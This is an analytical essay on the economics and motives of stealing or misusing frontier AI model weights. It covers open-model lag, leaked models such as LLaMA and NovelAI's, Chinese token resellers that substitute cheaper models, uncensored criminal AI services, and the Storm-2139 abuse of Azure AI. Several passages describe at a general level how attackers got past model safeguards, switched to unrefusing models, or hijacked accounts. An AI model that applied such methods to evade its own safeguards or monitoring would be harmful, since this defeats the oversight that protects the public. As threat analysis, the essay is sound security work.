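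The improvement is also short-lived. Researchers usually measure an open model's lag as the number of months between its release and that of the earliest closed model with the same score. On 29 May, Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimated that the lag had averaged four months since January 2026 on its general index of capabilities. The gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. In June, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) used a different index and found that GLM-5.2 was level with a closed model released 3.4 months earlier.

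Other measures give longer lags. AISI's tests, which cover only cybersecurity, put the best open models four to seven months behind, down from six to ten months for most of 2025. In October 2026 Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* listed a new estimate of six to seven months for cyber skills. CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind the frontier across five fields. The estimates differ partly because they use different tests and models, and the evidence doesn't establish a single correct figure. Four months is a fair assumption for general work but probably too short for hacking.

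A longer lead over open models helps the thief, but the usage required is still enormous. Spread over eight months, the 2 trillion tokens in the example come to about 8 billion a day. The lead also starts when the developer releases the model, so a thief who gets the weights two months after release, with open models four months behind, has two months left and needs about 33 billion tokens a day.

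These lags are all in the past, and a thief has to guess how long the next one will be. AISI cautions that its results don't predict whether open models will match the unusually large jumps in hacking ability it saw in Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 in April 2026. If they take longer, a stolen copy of one of those models would hold its value longer. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026), a theoretical study for RAND, models actors who weigh the value of an AI capability against the cost of acquiring it. Once a leading developer has shown that a capability is possible, better hardware, more efficient methods and the spread of knowledge make it cheaper to reproduce over the longer run, so more people can afford it but fewer of them need to steal it.

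Closed models overtake each other too. *AI #192*, by thezvi, described Google's Gemini 4 Carbon as apparently a large leap over Gemini 4 Argon, which Google had announced two weeks earlier. Customers couldn't yet use Carbon, so the claim rested on Google's announcement and early test scores. Once a better model is on sale, a customer can switch to it by changing a setting, while someone running stolen weights would have to steal the new model's weights as well.

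### Selling access, or selling the file

A thief who can't use 17 billion tokens a day might sell access to others. Having many customers would also keep the machines busy and lower *c*. Banerjee doubts that this could make money. He argues that a state such as Russia lacks the chips and the economies of scale to undercut OpenAI. He allows an exception for a stolen model that isn't on public sale and performs unusually well for its price, but he expects the victim to respond by releasing its best model and winning the customers back. He concedes in a footnote that corporate bureaucracy might slow this response.

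The arithmetic supports him. Suppose the reseller has fixed costs (*F*) of $10 million, spends $3 per million tokens to run the model (*c*), and charges $6, a 25 per cent discount on Opus 5.5. It has to sell about 3.3 trillion tokens before it makes a profit, or 28 billion a day over four months. Probably too few customers would trust a thief with their data to save a quarter of the bill. They could also buy access through hijacked accounts, where the victims pay the running costs. A chip shortage would also hamper countries much bigger than Russia. 80,000 Hours' *China's AI runs on American chips* puts American AI computing power at roughly 16 times China's.

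Banerjee's argument assumes competition on price, so it is weaker against a reseller who offers something the developer won't. A service that doesn't refuse requests, or one that accepts customers the developer turns away, could charge more than $8. Its profits would then come from customers who want control or who were denied access.

A thief who sells the weights avoids the costs of running the model, including renting chips. Banerjee suggests that other countries might pay $100 million or more for the weights of a frontier model. At $100 million, a theft that cost $10 million would return ten times the outlay. He isn't sure the weights are worth that much, partly because open models are so close behind and partly because the buyer would learn little about how to build a better model. He also assumes that only countries racing to build the most advanced AI would want to buy them.

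That leaves very few buyers, and the most likely ones are also the best equipped to steal the weights themselves. RAND cites an FBI director's suggestion that China has more than 175,000 hackers. A private seller would have to offer something such a country couldn't easily get, perhaps an insider's access to a particular laboratory. The seller also has trouble promising exclusivity, since a file can be sold twice.

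If a thief did sell the weights, cheap legal access wouldn't remove their motive, because they have no API bill to reduce. As with resold accounts, the substitution test has to be applied to the buyer.

### Saving the cost of training

A rival developer could compare the cost of theft with the cost of training its own model, a comparison that doesn't depend on the legal price *p*. The amounts are much larger than most API bills. RAND puts the cost of training at $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Gemini Ultra, so stealing an equivalent model for $10 million would save $68 million or almost $190 million, respectively.

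A rival laboratory that steals a model to save the cost of training one would not accept cheaper API access instead, because it wants to own a model and the API only lets it use one. Even with free access to Opus 5.5, it would have no weights to develop further or sell under its own name. Distillation could shorten its training but would not give it the finished model. The laboratory would keep the stolen weights whatever Anthropic charged for access, so its demand is control-driven under the substitution test, even though its reason for stealing is financial.

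Such a rival is also better placed than other thieves to use the weights. Banerjee's case against resale depends on the thief lacking chips and scale, but an established AI company may have both, as well as paying customers. Its main risk would be discovery, because selling the stolen model to the public would let the victim test it, and the company could lose its business if the victim proved the theft.

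The rival gains less than the full training cost, however, because it can already start from an open model for free. The theft saves only the cost of bringing that model up to the frontier, and Epoch AI estimates that open models generally reach the current frontier level in about four months without any theft. Because the weights come without the training recipe, the rival would have to pay for the next model or steal that too.

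### Where the calculation fails

In the formula, *F* is a sum that the thief must recover through cheaper tokens. States don't have to recover it. RAND warns that the full price of an attack is a poor guide to what a state will attempt, because a state that has already paid for its hackers and tools spends comparatively little on each further operation. State budgets are also large. The US Department of Defense allocated at least $3.7 billion to cyber operations in 2020, and outside estimates for North Korea range from about $400 million to $800 million. The assumed $10 million would be about 0.3 per cent of the American figure and at most 2.5 per cent of the North Korean one. An agency that expects useful intelligence from the model can spend that much without comparing it with Anthropic's price for the same tokens.

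An unreleased model has no *p* to put into the formula. While Anthropic limited Mythos Preview to selected organisations, a thief who wanted it would have had to estimate the value of the head start instead.

Even for models on general sale, *p* can change between the planning of a theft and the end of the model's useful life. The Decoder reported that Anthropic charged $15 for input and $75 for output with Opus 4, released in May 2025, and $5 and $25 with Opus 4.5 that November. In the same three-to-one blend, the price fell from $30 to $10, and then to $8 with Opus 5.5. If *F* stays at $10 million and *c* at $3, break-even rises from about 370 billion tokens to 1.4 trillion and then to 2 trillion. Anthropic says Opus 5.5 also uses fewer tokens per task, so typical work costs about 40 per cent less than on Opus 5, although the price per token fell by only 20 per cent.

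Meanwhile, renting chips has become more expensive for the thief. Sarı's median price for the newest chips was $2.12 an hour in October 2024 and well over twice that two years later. The comparison is rough, because the listings change from month to month and newer chips do more work in an hour. But a developer that buys computing power in bulk and keeps it in use can probably keep cutting its price below what a thief with rented, half-idle machines can match. A thief who budgeted at Opus 4's prices but had to recover the money at Opus 5.5's would need more than five times as many tokens as planned.

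## Hobbyists and buyers of cheap unofficial access

Few people could save money by stealing a frontier model themselves, but many use AI models without permission, often partly to save money. The comparison with film piracy is most likely to hold for hobbyists who download leaked models and customers who buy access from unofficial sellers.

### Three leaked models

The NovelAI leak resembles film piracy more closely than any other AI leak does. NovelAI sells subscriptions to tools that write stories and draw anime-style pictures. On 6 October 2022 an intruder got into its code repositories, and free copies of its image models soon spread online. NovelAI acknowledged the breach, but nobody has publicly identified the intruder. Subscriptions cost $10 to $25 a month at the time, and the model could run on a good gaming PC. For someone who already owned such a PC, a copy cost almost nothing,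 so avoiding even a small fee could be a reason to take one.

Even so, hobbyists got more than a saving from the copy, because they could blend NovelAI's weights into other image models and share the results under new names, which no subscription allowed. People were still arguing about this seven months later. On the page of a community-made model, an anonymous user warned that people who distributed pirated copies were responsible for doing so, and that people who posted pictures made with them might be too (stopleakedmodel, 2023, *2022年10月6日NovelAIのGitHubとセカンダリリポジトリ不正なアクセスで学習済みモデルが流出*). The complaint doesn't prove that the model contained NovelAI's weights.

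NovelAI had built its model on Stable Diffusion, which anyone could download free from August 2022, so the theft doesn't count as a theft of frontier weights. Still, because of it, Bengio and colleagues' finding of no confirmed weight theft makes sense only if it is limited to leading models. Stable Diffusion itself reportedly leaked on 4chan, an anonymous message board, shortly before its release. 4chan users made pornographic deepfakes of celebrities with it, according to the AI Incident Database's *Incident 314*. Price is a poor explanation for that leak because the model was about to be free.

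Price explains the leak of Meta's language model LLaMA even less well. Meta released LLaMA in February 2023 for approved researchers to download, as the US Senate's *Hawley Meta LLAMA Letter* (2023) recounts, and charged them nothing. Anyone in the AI community could apply. About a week after Meta began taking requests, a 4chan user called "llamanon" posted a link to the weights in a discussion of chatbots, according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s LLaMA leaks* (2023). Vice's *Facebook’s Powerful Large Language Model Leaks Online* called this the first public leak of a major technology company's proprietary AI model.

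The uploader already had the file, so they were not trying to get it more cheaply. Somebody then posted the link on LLaMA's own GitHub page, and Analytics India Magazine's *Meta’s LLaMA Leaked to the Public, Thanks To 4chan* describes the post as mocking the application process. That looks more like resentment of gatekeeping than an attempt to save money.

The people who downloaded the leaked LLaMA weights probably had mixed motives. Computing's *Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online* mentions AI researchers among them, and some may have wanted to avoid the inconvenience of filling in a form and waiting for an answer, which is part of the price. Hobbyists with no research post would have expected Meta to turn them down, so they count as denied demand. The uses reported at the time were mostly harmless. gHacks' *Brace for impact* (2023) reproduces a post by an early user who had loaded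 the smallest version into about 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, roughly what one expensive gaming card holds, and was "running some fun prompts".

In July 2023 Meta released a successor, Llama 2, for anyone to download and for most commercial uses, so hobbyists had little reason to look for the old file. Llama 2 was also a set of weights, and it gave users the same freedom to run the model unobserved and alter it. Their switch to a convenient legal version seems to support the piracy model, but it shows only that they would accept lawful weights, not whether they would have accepted a cheap API.

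The Mistral leak is also consistent with demand driven by control rather than price. In late January 2024 an anonymous account uploaded a model called miqu-1-70b to Hugging Face. Within days Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, confirmed that an employee of an early-access customer had leaked a compressed copy of an older Mistral model. Mistral Medium, the company's closest commercial product, cost a few euros per million tokens, so light users could get something similar for very little money, but they couldn't buy a copy to keep. Hobbyists ran the leaked model at home and adapted it, until free models such as Meta's Llama 3, released that April, gave them a strong lawful alternative. It is hard to measure how far interest in the leaked file then fell, because a free download has no sales figures.

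### A Discord group and a model nobody could buy

On 7 April 2026 Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, a model restricted to selected organisations. A handful of people in a private online forum started using it that day and continued regularly for the next two weeks, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic’s Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* (2026). They belonged to a group on the chat service Discord that looks for information about unreleased AI models. One of them told Bloomberg that they were "interested in playing around with new models, not wreaking havoc with them", according to Security Boulevard's *Unauthorized Users Reportedly Gain Access to Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model* (2026).

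Their use of the model is consistent with that. Tech Brew's *A random Discord group got Anthropic’s Mythos before CISA did* reports that they built simple websites, and the longer extract in Slashdot's *Anthropic's Mythos Model Is Being Accessed by Unauthorized Users* adds that they sent it no prompts about cybersecurity. Both details come from a person who feared reprisals and had good reason to make the group sound harmless. Avoiding hacking would also have made the group less conspicuous. Anthropic said it was investigating and had no evidence that the incident had affected its own systems.

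The group gained access to the model but never had its weights, so somebody could still log its requests or cut it off. People who mainly wanted to use a model unobserved would be unlikely to choose this arrangement, so the case gives little support to the view that control drives demand.

The Mythos Preview case doesn't support the price view either, because the model had no public price to avoid. If Anthropic had put it on general sale that day, the group's members might well have subscribed, which would make their demand denied demand. But people who collect unreleased models may value having them early, in which case a general release would only have shifted their attention to the next unreleased model. One member claimed that the group already had other unreleased Anthropic models.

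### What unofficial access costs

The clearest evidence of price-sensitive demand comes from the trade in unofficial accounts and tokens, most of it in China. Anthropic doesn't sell Claude in mainland China, yet Qian's *How to Use Banned US Models in China* found many ways to buy it on the shopping site Taobao in 2025. The most popular Claude seller had more than 50,000 transactions, 7,000 of them repeat purchases. Judging by the reviews, many buyers were computing students.

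Larger customers tend to use "transfer stations", services outside China that pass requests to an American model and send back the answers. *How to Buy Cheap Claude Tokens in China* (Qian, 2026) found that they usually charged one yuan for tokens that officially cost a dollar. Their customers include professors, students, individual developers and companies.

Asking prices vary widely. The table also includes a bulk offer quoted by skybrian in *An inside look at the relay market powering token resellers and fraud* and an account rental found by Cheng in *The Indonesians Paid $1 to Open Claude Accounts for Chinese Strangers*. It uses an exchange rate of about 6.6 yuan to the dollar.

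| Offer | Date | Asking price | Official price | Share of official price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine Claude Pro account, VPN included (Qian) | 2025 | $27 a month | $20 a month | 135% |
| Claude Pro through an unofficial website (Qian) | 2025 | $9 a month | $20 a month | 45% |
| Tokens from a transfer station (Qian) | May 2026 | 1 yuan (about $0.15) | $1 | 15% |
| Bulk Anthropic credit (skybrian) | July 2026 | 425 yuan (about $64) | $3,333 | 2% |
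| Rented Claude Pro account (Cheng) | November 2026 | $80 a month | $20 a month in 2025 | 400% |

These are advertised prices, and some sellers may never deliver. Cheng found no verifiable reviews of the $80 service and no evidence of how long its accounts lasted.

The size of the market is uncertain. In one Beijing office building, six of about 30 tenants sell access to Claude and other models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. DT Next's *Underground market for Anthropic’s Claude surges in China to circumvent blockage* puts the number of resellers nationwide in the tens of thousands, but the figure comes from a South Korean newspaper that doesn't appear to have counted them itself. Caixin Global reports that American agencies allege Chinese AI companies also send distillation requests through transfer stations,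 so bargain hunters may not be the only buyers.

Resellers can charge so little partly because someone else often pays. Willison (2026), summarising an investigation by Matt Lenhard, mentions free-trial abuse and stolen credit cards. Tom's Hardware's *Chinese grey market sells Claude API access at 90% off* adds stolen credentials. Greig describes companies that paid for this kind of trade when their accounts were hijacked. Nobody has established how much of the cheap supply is stolen, and Qian thinks the share from stolen or fraudulent cards is difficult to verify.

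For people willing to break the rules to save money, buying from a transfer station is much cheaper than stealing weights. At 15 cents on the dollar, the $8 blend of Opus 5.5 tokens from the earlier example costs $1.20. Running the stolen model to produce the same tokens costs the thief $3, even if the theft itself cost nothing.

### Whether buyers get the model they paid for

A discount is worth less if the seller quietly supplies a weaker model. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Real Money, Fake Models*, identified 17 unofficial services that researchers had used in 187 academic papers. Most of the authors worked in places such as China where access to leading models is restricted. Zhang and colleagues then examined three of the services closely. (Qian says they audited all 17, but the detailed tests covered only these three.)

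One test checked 24 model offerings for "fingerprints", characteristic patterns in a model's answers to carefully chosen questions, and 11 failed. On a set of medical questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84 per cent through the official API and about 37 per cent through each of the three unofficial services. A failed fingerprint test is good evidence, but not proof, that the model was swapped. Poor performance can also have other causes, such as altered instructions.

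*What the Middleman Delivers* (Wu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models on 20 services. The researchers chose questions that GPT-6 Astra or Claude Opus 5 usually answered correctly and cheaper models usually got wrong, asked each question five times, and compared the results with those from the official API. Seven of the ten services that charged less than the official price behaved differently from the official model, as did two of the ten that charged the same or more. In the worst case, a cheap service got 41 per cent of the Opus questions right when the official model got them all right.

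If price made no difference, a gap this wide between the two groups would appear by chance about 7 times in 100. The sample also wasn't random, and when Wu and colleagues repeated the tests 11 to 18 days later, seven of 35 service-model pairs had changed category. A low price is still a useful warning sign, but three of the cheap services passed the first round, and this kind of test can miss a substitute closely related to the real model.

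Five services also reported between 4,200 and 60,000 more input tokens than the official API did for identical requests. Wu and colleagues could confirm that one of the five billed for the extra tokens. If a seller charges 15 per cent of the official price per token but bills a 1,000-token request as 5,200 tokens, the buyer pays 78 per cent of the official input price.

A buyer of unofficial tokens may not notice for weeks that they got the wrong model, because either model answers easy questions decently, whereas film pirates can usually tell within minutes whether they got the right film. This makes the low prices weaker evidence about demand, since some customers who seem to be buying Claude at 15 cents on the dollar are really buying a cheap model at a normal price. There may be fewer customers who would insist on Claude itself than the sales figures suggest.

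### Bargain hunters and people who cannot buy

Wu and colleagues sent all their requests from the United States and chose services with English-language sites that accepted cards or PayPal. Most customers in that market could buy directly from OpenAI or Anthropic, so their demand for the cheap services is presumably driven by price. If the developer matched the unofficial price, these customers would have no obvious reason to stay with a seller who might substitute a different model.

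In China, cheap unofficial access also gets buyers round a ban, so their motive is clearer when the unofficial price is higher than the official one. Someone who pays $27 for a $20 subscription wants access that the developer won't sell them where they live, and isn't trying to save money, even if part of the difference pays for the VPN. Most of these buyers would probably take an ordinary account if Anthropic offered one, since it would cost them less, so this is denied demand.

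Some buyers of unofficial access don't get much of a bargain. Xiaopai Liu, who runs a small image-generation company in China, told Cheng that he usually needs six or seven accounts on Claude's Max plan to get through his work, and that he has lost nearly 20 accounts to bans. He kept replacing them because Claude left him with about one unsolved problem a week, while a rival OpenAI model left him with five. An official account would spare him the bans. Another buyer, the researcher Macheng Shen, paid about $190 for a Max account and never managed to log in.

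Someone who pays a transfer station 15 cents on the dollar is harder to classify. If Anthropic opened sales in China at full price, his bill would rise almost sevenfold, and he might stay with the transfer station or switch to a Chinese model. He would probably switch to official access only if it were both lawful and much cheaper than full price. The substitution test assumes both conditions, so he passes it, but a developer would have to meet both to win him over.

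Some of these customers may be buying secrecy. A reseller's account hides them from the model's developer, and some Taobao listings advertised that they worked with SillyTavern, a chat program popular for role-play, which may include material that the official apps discourage. But the reseller can read everything they send. Chinese developers told Qian that some resellers make their real profit by selling these records, a claim she could not verify. People who accept that risk for a discount don't place much value on privacy in general, though a few may prefer to have a stranger see their messages rather than Anthropic. Some Chinese developers have built their own relays to keep their data away from resellers.

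### Why this demand rarely reaches for weights

These buyers want a capable model that works, and most seem ready to change suppliers to get one. WIRED's *How People in China Keep Outsmarting Anthropic’s Geolocation Restrictions* quotes Chinese engineers and academics who prefer Claude for writing code, although they could use strong Chinese open models. But after Google released Gemini 4 Neon in November 2026, the model solved a problem for Liu that Claude had not, and he added three Gemini accounts. If he loses another Claude account, he may spend the money on Gemini instead.

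Liu's fallback is therefore a subscription from another company. A hobbyist who wants a model to run and modify at home can download an open one, as LLaMA's users did once Meta allowed it. Neither would gain by stealing a frontier model.

None of the reporting on the market mentions customers asking for frontier weights, but this is weaker evidence of low demand than it seems, because no seller is known to have had any to offer. Customers also can't steal the weights from Anthropic themselves, even if they want them. The prices are better evidence, because at those prices even a price-sensitive buyer with no scruples would choose the transfer station.

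That conclusion depends on unofficial access remaining available. If developers shut most of it down, its customers would have to pay more, use another model or go without. Even the most determined would find a hosted open model cheaper than stealing weights, so a crackdown on resellers seems unlikely to push them to theft. It could change the plans of a company with more money and more at stake.

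### If somebody else leaked the file

Hobbyists could matter a great deal without stealing anything. The LLaMA and NovelAI leaks suggest that once somebody posts a set of weights, copies spread within days. The typical hobbyist isn't interested in theft, but the weights could still be leaked by a single unusual hobbyist or by an employee who thinks the model should be public, and a lower subscription price would not change that employee's mind.

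The file's size would limit who could run it at first. The early LLaMA user needed 22 gigabytes of graphics memory, while a three-terabyte frontier model would need more than a hundred times as much. Hobbyists are good at compressing models, and the leaked Mistral file was a compressed copy. But a three-terabyte model compressed to a quarter of its size would still fill more than 30 graphics cards with 22 gigabytes each.

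A group could share the cost. On the earlier assumptions, 32 rented chips cost about $4,200 a day, or about $25 a month for each of 5,000 members. If the chips are busy half the time, each member gets roughly 275,000 tokens a day. The monthly price is slightly more than Claude Pro cost in 2025, so the group would attract few people who only wanted to save money. It would more likely attract people who wanted a model without refusals, or whom the developer would not serve.

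So a leaked frontier model would probably attract fewer hobbyists than LLaMA did, and would lose many of them when open models caught up. Until then, enthusiasts would keep copies available, write instructions and produce versions with the refusals removed. Anyone who wanted the weights for a harmful purpose but lacked the skill to steal them could download what the enthusiasts shared.

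## Criminals who want unmonitored use

Most criminals seem to use AI services that record their requests and can close their accounts, despite having good reason to avoid such services. In *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime*, Hughes, Collier and Thomas (2026) drew on more than 100 million posts from underground forums and chat channels. They found that criminals had mostly taken up mainstream, legal AI products rather than tools built for crime.

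The posts describe fairly ordinary uses. Skilled members asked AI models the coding questions they would once have looked up, while beginners found ready-made scripts more useful. AI had its largest effects in businesses that criminals had already automated, such as social media bots, manipulation of search results and some romance scams. None of these uses obviously needs a frontier model, let alone a stolen one. But the study leaves out serious organised crime, where one would expect to find criminals with the money to run a frontier model.

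### Why criminals put up with monitoring

Safeguards matter less to a criminal who can get round them. Cisco Talos, Cisco's security research arm, studied logs that attackers had left behind after using commercial coding tools. Most had got the models to help without much trouble, and one who met a refusal switched to an uncensored model that completed the task. Hughes and colleagues, however, found signs that safeguards were limiting new kinds of harm.

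The two findings may describe different people. Talos could study only attackers who had used these tools and left traces, so it missed anyone who gave up after a few refusals and anyone careful enough to run an open model and delete the logs. Forum posts cover more of the people who gave up.

If safeguards are easy to get round, stolen weights offer a criminal little that an ordinary account doesn't. Better safeguards would therefore make an unrestricted copy more valuable, even as they reduced the harm done through legal accounts. More effective account bans would have the same effect. Criminals now avoid bans by pooling accounts and registering new ones automatically, according to the May 2026 edition of Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker*.

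More ambitious criminals have also managed without stolen weights, as far as anyone has reported. In the same edition, Google described the first zero-day exploit (an attack on a flaw unknown to the software's maker) that it believed attackers had developed with AI. Criminals had planned to use it on a large scale. Google was highly confident that an AI model had helped, but didn't think the model was Gemini.

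In September, Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) reported that Google had yet to see attackers use a fully autonomous system against real targets. By 16 November, according to Khaama Press' *Autonomous Cyberattacks*, Google had found attackers using a system that combined several AI models to automate both the search for software flaws and their exploitation. Evidence about what criminals need from AI goes out of date quickly, so the evidence Hughes and colleagues published in March may no longer hold.

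### What "uncensored" services sell

Some criminals pay extra for a model without refusals. *Malla* (2024), a study of malicious services built on language models, recorded 2023 asking prices of €109 a month for WormGPT and €90 for FraudGPT. Evil-GPT cost only $10. A ChatGPT subscription cost $20 a month at the time.

These prices give a rough lower bound on *K*, the value of control. Someone who paid about $120 a month for WormGPT instead of $20 for ChatGPT valued the lack of refusals at $100 a month or more. The 32 rented chips assumed earlier for a frontier model would cost about $126,000 a month, so no single customer of this kind could justify running one. About 1,050 such customers could together cover the rent, but not the cost of the theft.

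A market of that size is plausible. *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025) mentions Muah.AI, a service running on uncensored models that reportedly had over 14,000 active users, many of them paying $19.99 a month. If all 14,000 paid, the service would take in about $280,000 a month. But such a service can run on open weights, so stolen weights would have to attract enough extra customers to cover their extra cost.

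Lin and colleagues identified 11,598 uncensored models on Hugging Face. They also looked at 188 web applications listed in ordinary directories of AI tools and found that 173 of the 543 models behind them, or 32 per cent, were uncensored. These figures show that models without refusals are easy to get, but they are weaker evidence about crime. Much of the use is erotic role-play, and the most downloaded model on the list, with over 19 million downloads, is a general-purpose Mistral model that came without moderation.

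The researchers found 32 listings related to uncensored models on three underground forums. Experienced members were teaching newcomers to build their own substitutes for WormGPT and FraudGPT, so a criminal with modest needs could get an unmonitored model without paying a specialist seller. Google Cloud has acknowledged that there is no direct way to prevent criminals from developing their own AI tools. However, Hughes and colleagues describe offline open models as weaker, slower and demanding on hardware.

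By 2026 the trade looked more professional. Trellix, a security company, found forum services with price tiers, support and sometimes customer reviews. Rapid7, another security company, reported that most sellers used commercial models with the safeguards bypassed, adapted open-weight models, or both, rather than building their own. Nobody seems to have a reliable count of how many sellers use each.

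Sellers promised privacy and reduced logging as well as uncensored answers, so they evidently thought customers cared about being watched. These promises could be false. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) described Xanthorox, a service advertised as a "bespoke, privacy preserving self-hosted AI" that actually ran on several commercial products, including Gemini. Google, one of the companies its customers had paid to avoid, shut down the accounts behind the service.

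### Storm-2139 and what the legal product refused

The best-documented case of criminals paying for bypassed safeguards concerns images. In December 2024, Microsoft filed suit in Virginia against ten unidentified people over misuse of the Azure cloud service through which it sells businesses access to OpenAI's models. Two months later, in *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* (2025), Microsoft called the network Storm-2139 and named four alleged developers, in Iran, Britain, Hong Kong and Vietnam.

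Hackread's *Microsoft Disrupts Storm-2139 for LLMjacking and Azure AI Exploitation* reports that members of Storm-2139 allegedly used customer logins exposed online, changed what the AI services would do, and resold the access with instructions for making forbidden images. Microsoft's proposed *Amended Complaint* says the results included non-consensual intimate images of celebrities. The trade publication Information Security Buzz describes three tiers: creators who built the tools, providers who distributed them, and users who made the images. CyberScoop reported that Microsoft had identified two more participants, in Illinois and Florida, and was preparing to refer the matter to prosecutors. All of this is Microsoft's account, made in support of its own lawsuit.

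These users wanted pictures that Microsoft's safeguards were meant to block, so a free Azure account would not have satisfied them. Their demand was driven by control rather than price, but only by control over what the model would generate. They still sent every request through Microsoft's servers, where the company could detect it.

They could have had more privacy by running an open image model such as Stable Diffusion at home. Perhaps the closed model made better pictures, or they had no suitable computer and didn't want the bother. Either way, some people who wanted forbidden output chose a closed service over free weights. We don't know what they would have paid for the closed model's weights, because Microsoft's customers were paying for the computing.

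### Cobalt Strike

Criminals have wanted a restricted commercial product before. Cobalt Strike lets security testers imitate an intruder who is already inside a client's network. Its owner, Fortra, vets buyers and for years charged about $3,500 per user per year. Criminals used it to break into networks, mostly with cracked copies that had the licence check removed.

Price probably did not deter criminals from buying Cobalt Strike. A ransomware gang may demand hundreds of thousands of dollars from one victim, so $3,500 is a small expense. Chats leaked from the Conti gang in 2022 indicate that it spent $60,000 to get a genuine licence, half on the licence and half on paying a legitimate company to buy it secretly for the gang. Conti was willing to pay well over the normal price, but Fortra would not knowingly sell to criminals.

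Free tools for similar work were already available. Metasploit, the best known, came out in 2003, nine years before Cobalt Strike. Many criminals still preferred a cracked copy of Cobalt Strike, which was polished, reliable and familiar to the people they worked with. A free, unmonitored tool evidently doesn't end demand for a better one that criminals aren't supposed to have.

The enforcement campaign began in March 2023, when a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and Health-ISAC, a security group for the health industry, to disrupt servers running cracked copies of Fortra's Cobalt Strike. During one week in June 2024, police forces led by Britain's National Crime Agency and coordinated by Europol flagged 690 internet addresses linked to criminal use. Hosting companies had taken down 593 of them (86 per cent) by the end of the week. In March 2025 Fortra said that the number of unauthorised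 copies it observed had fallen by 80 per cent in two years. Fortra has an interest in reporting success, and criminals may also have hidden their copies better, but a fall that large is probably real.

Some attackers moved to free tools. Microsoft reported in August 2022 that attackers were adopting Sliver, an open-source alternative, and others later took up similar programs such as Havoc. Because the move started before the court order, the campaign can't have been the only cause. Free tools had improved, and defenders had become good at spotting Cobalt Strike. The campaign probably made Cobalt Strike harder to misuse but did less to reduce the number of break-ins.

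If AI follows the same course, criminals will prefer the best closed model while they can get it cheaply and settle for open models when they can't. But the comparison fails because AI needs much more expensive hardware. Cobalt Strike runs on a cheap rented server, while the $60,000 that Conti spent on a Cobalt Strike licence would rent the assumed 32 chips for only two weeks. Google's researchers, quoted by Help Net Security, call the cost of premium models and powerful computing "one of the primary barriers" for attackers who want to use AI.

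Criminals can also steal computing power. The National CIO Review's *AI Agents Are Taking Over More of the Cyberattack Workflow* describes an intruder who set up AI services and powerful machines inside a victim's cloud account, then tried to get more graphics processors. Someone could run stolen weights that way for a while, but 32 chips are hard to hide for months from the company paying for them. The thief would also have to leave the valuable weights on a machine that its owner could inspect at any time.

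Most criminals who used Cobalt Strike didn't crack it themselves, because cracked copies were already in circulation. No stolen frontier model is known to be circulating, so the first criminal who wanted one would have to break into a leading developer or find somebody who had.

If a frontier model leaked, police would also have a harder job than they do with Cobalt Strike. Investigators can scan the internet for Cobalt Strike's servers because those servers have to communicate with the machines they control. A model running on a gang's own hardware needs no such connections. A campaign like the one against Cobalt Strike could shut down public services that offered the model but would probably miss private copies.

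### Stealing weights for ransom or sale

A thief may not want to use the model himself. He could threaten to publish the weights unless the developer paid, or sell them to someone else. Neither plan requires the hardware needed to run the model.

Bengio and colleagues found no confirmed weight theft up to December 2025, so there was also no confirmed ransom or sale of stolen weights by then. But a developer that quietly paid a ransom would have left no public trace. Google Threat Intelligence Group saw no direct attacks on frontier models in 2025 by the state-backed and influence groups it tracks, but that statement doesn't cover ordinary criminals.

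The nearest documented case involved stolen credentials. In March 2026 a criminal group called TeamPCP claimed responsibility for tampering with several widely used software projects, including LiteLLM, which connects applications to AI models. The group collected passwords and access keys from organisations that used the software. Google Threat Intelligence Group says it then made money from them through partnerships with ransomware and extortion groups. So those who break in need not be those who demand payment, and a group that got hold of weights might have partners ready to exploit them.

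Extortion over weights would still be difficult. The developer could never be sure that the thief had deleted every copy, so paying would give it little protection. It would also benefit from delay, because the threat weakens as open models catch up. Gangs can instead threaten to publish customer records or internal documents, which are smaller and easier to steal than several terabytes of weights. But releasing a model with dangerous abilities could embarrass a developer and harm the public in ways that a leaked customer list would not.

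A criminal could get the file by paying or threatening an employee. Nevo told Rodriguez and Harris that no head of a leading laboratory could name 50 employees who were each at least 98 per cent certain not to steal the weights. With 50 people at 98 per cent, the chance that none would steal them is 0.98 to the fiftieth power, or about 36 per cent. The 98 per cent is an illustration, and the calculation assumes that each person decides independently. Still, this insider risk explains why a gang with enough money might get the weights without brilliant hackers.

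Criminals who bought stolen weights would pay as much for the hardware to run them as any other user, so governments and AI companies remain the more likely buyers.

Neither price nor control drives an extortionist's demand for stolen weights. In the substitution test, he would not swap the weights for a free subscription, but he has no use for control of the model either. He wants the developer's money, and the weights are useful to him only because the developer wants to keep them private, so no form of access would remove his demand.

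### Whether open models are good enough

How much control a criminal needs over a model depends on what he uses it for. A scammer who wants fluent emails can get them from an ordinary account, though he would prefer a free one. A developer would ban anyone who openly used its model to attack hospitals, so an attacker needs some control, but an open model or a misused account may give him enough.

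Most criminals now probably use commercial products, get past the refusals often enough, and can turn to open models when that fails. This would explain why criminals who plainly dislike oversight haven't produced an obvious market for frontier weights. It also fits the behaviour of attackers who moved from Cobalt Strike to free tools.

The argument is weaker where a small difference in ability decides whether an attack works. AISI put the best open models four to seven months behind closed ones on cybersecurity. If a closed model can find flaws that no open model can, a gang that ran it without safeguards would have those months to attack before open models caught up. Renting 32 chips for four months costs about $500,000, which a successful ransomware gang could recover from a few victims. The main obstacles would then be stealing the weights and the risk of provoking a determined investigation.

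The same question applies to people who want to build biological weapons, who are fewer but could do more harm. Bengio and colleagues report that several companies released models in 2025 with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out meaningful help to novices trying to develop such weapons. Someone with that aim would need a model without those safeguards and would care little about cost per token. But they might not need to steal one if an open model was likely to be as capable within a year. Theft makes the most sense for an attacker who is in a hurry or expects open models to remain incapable of the task.

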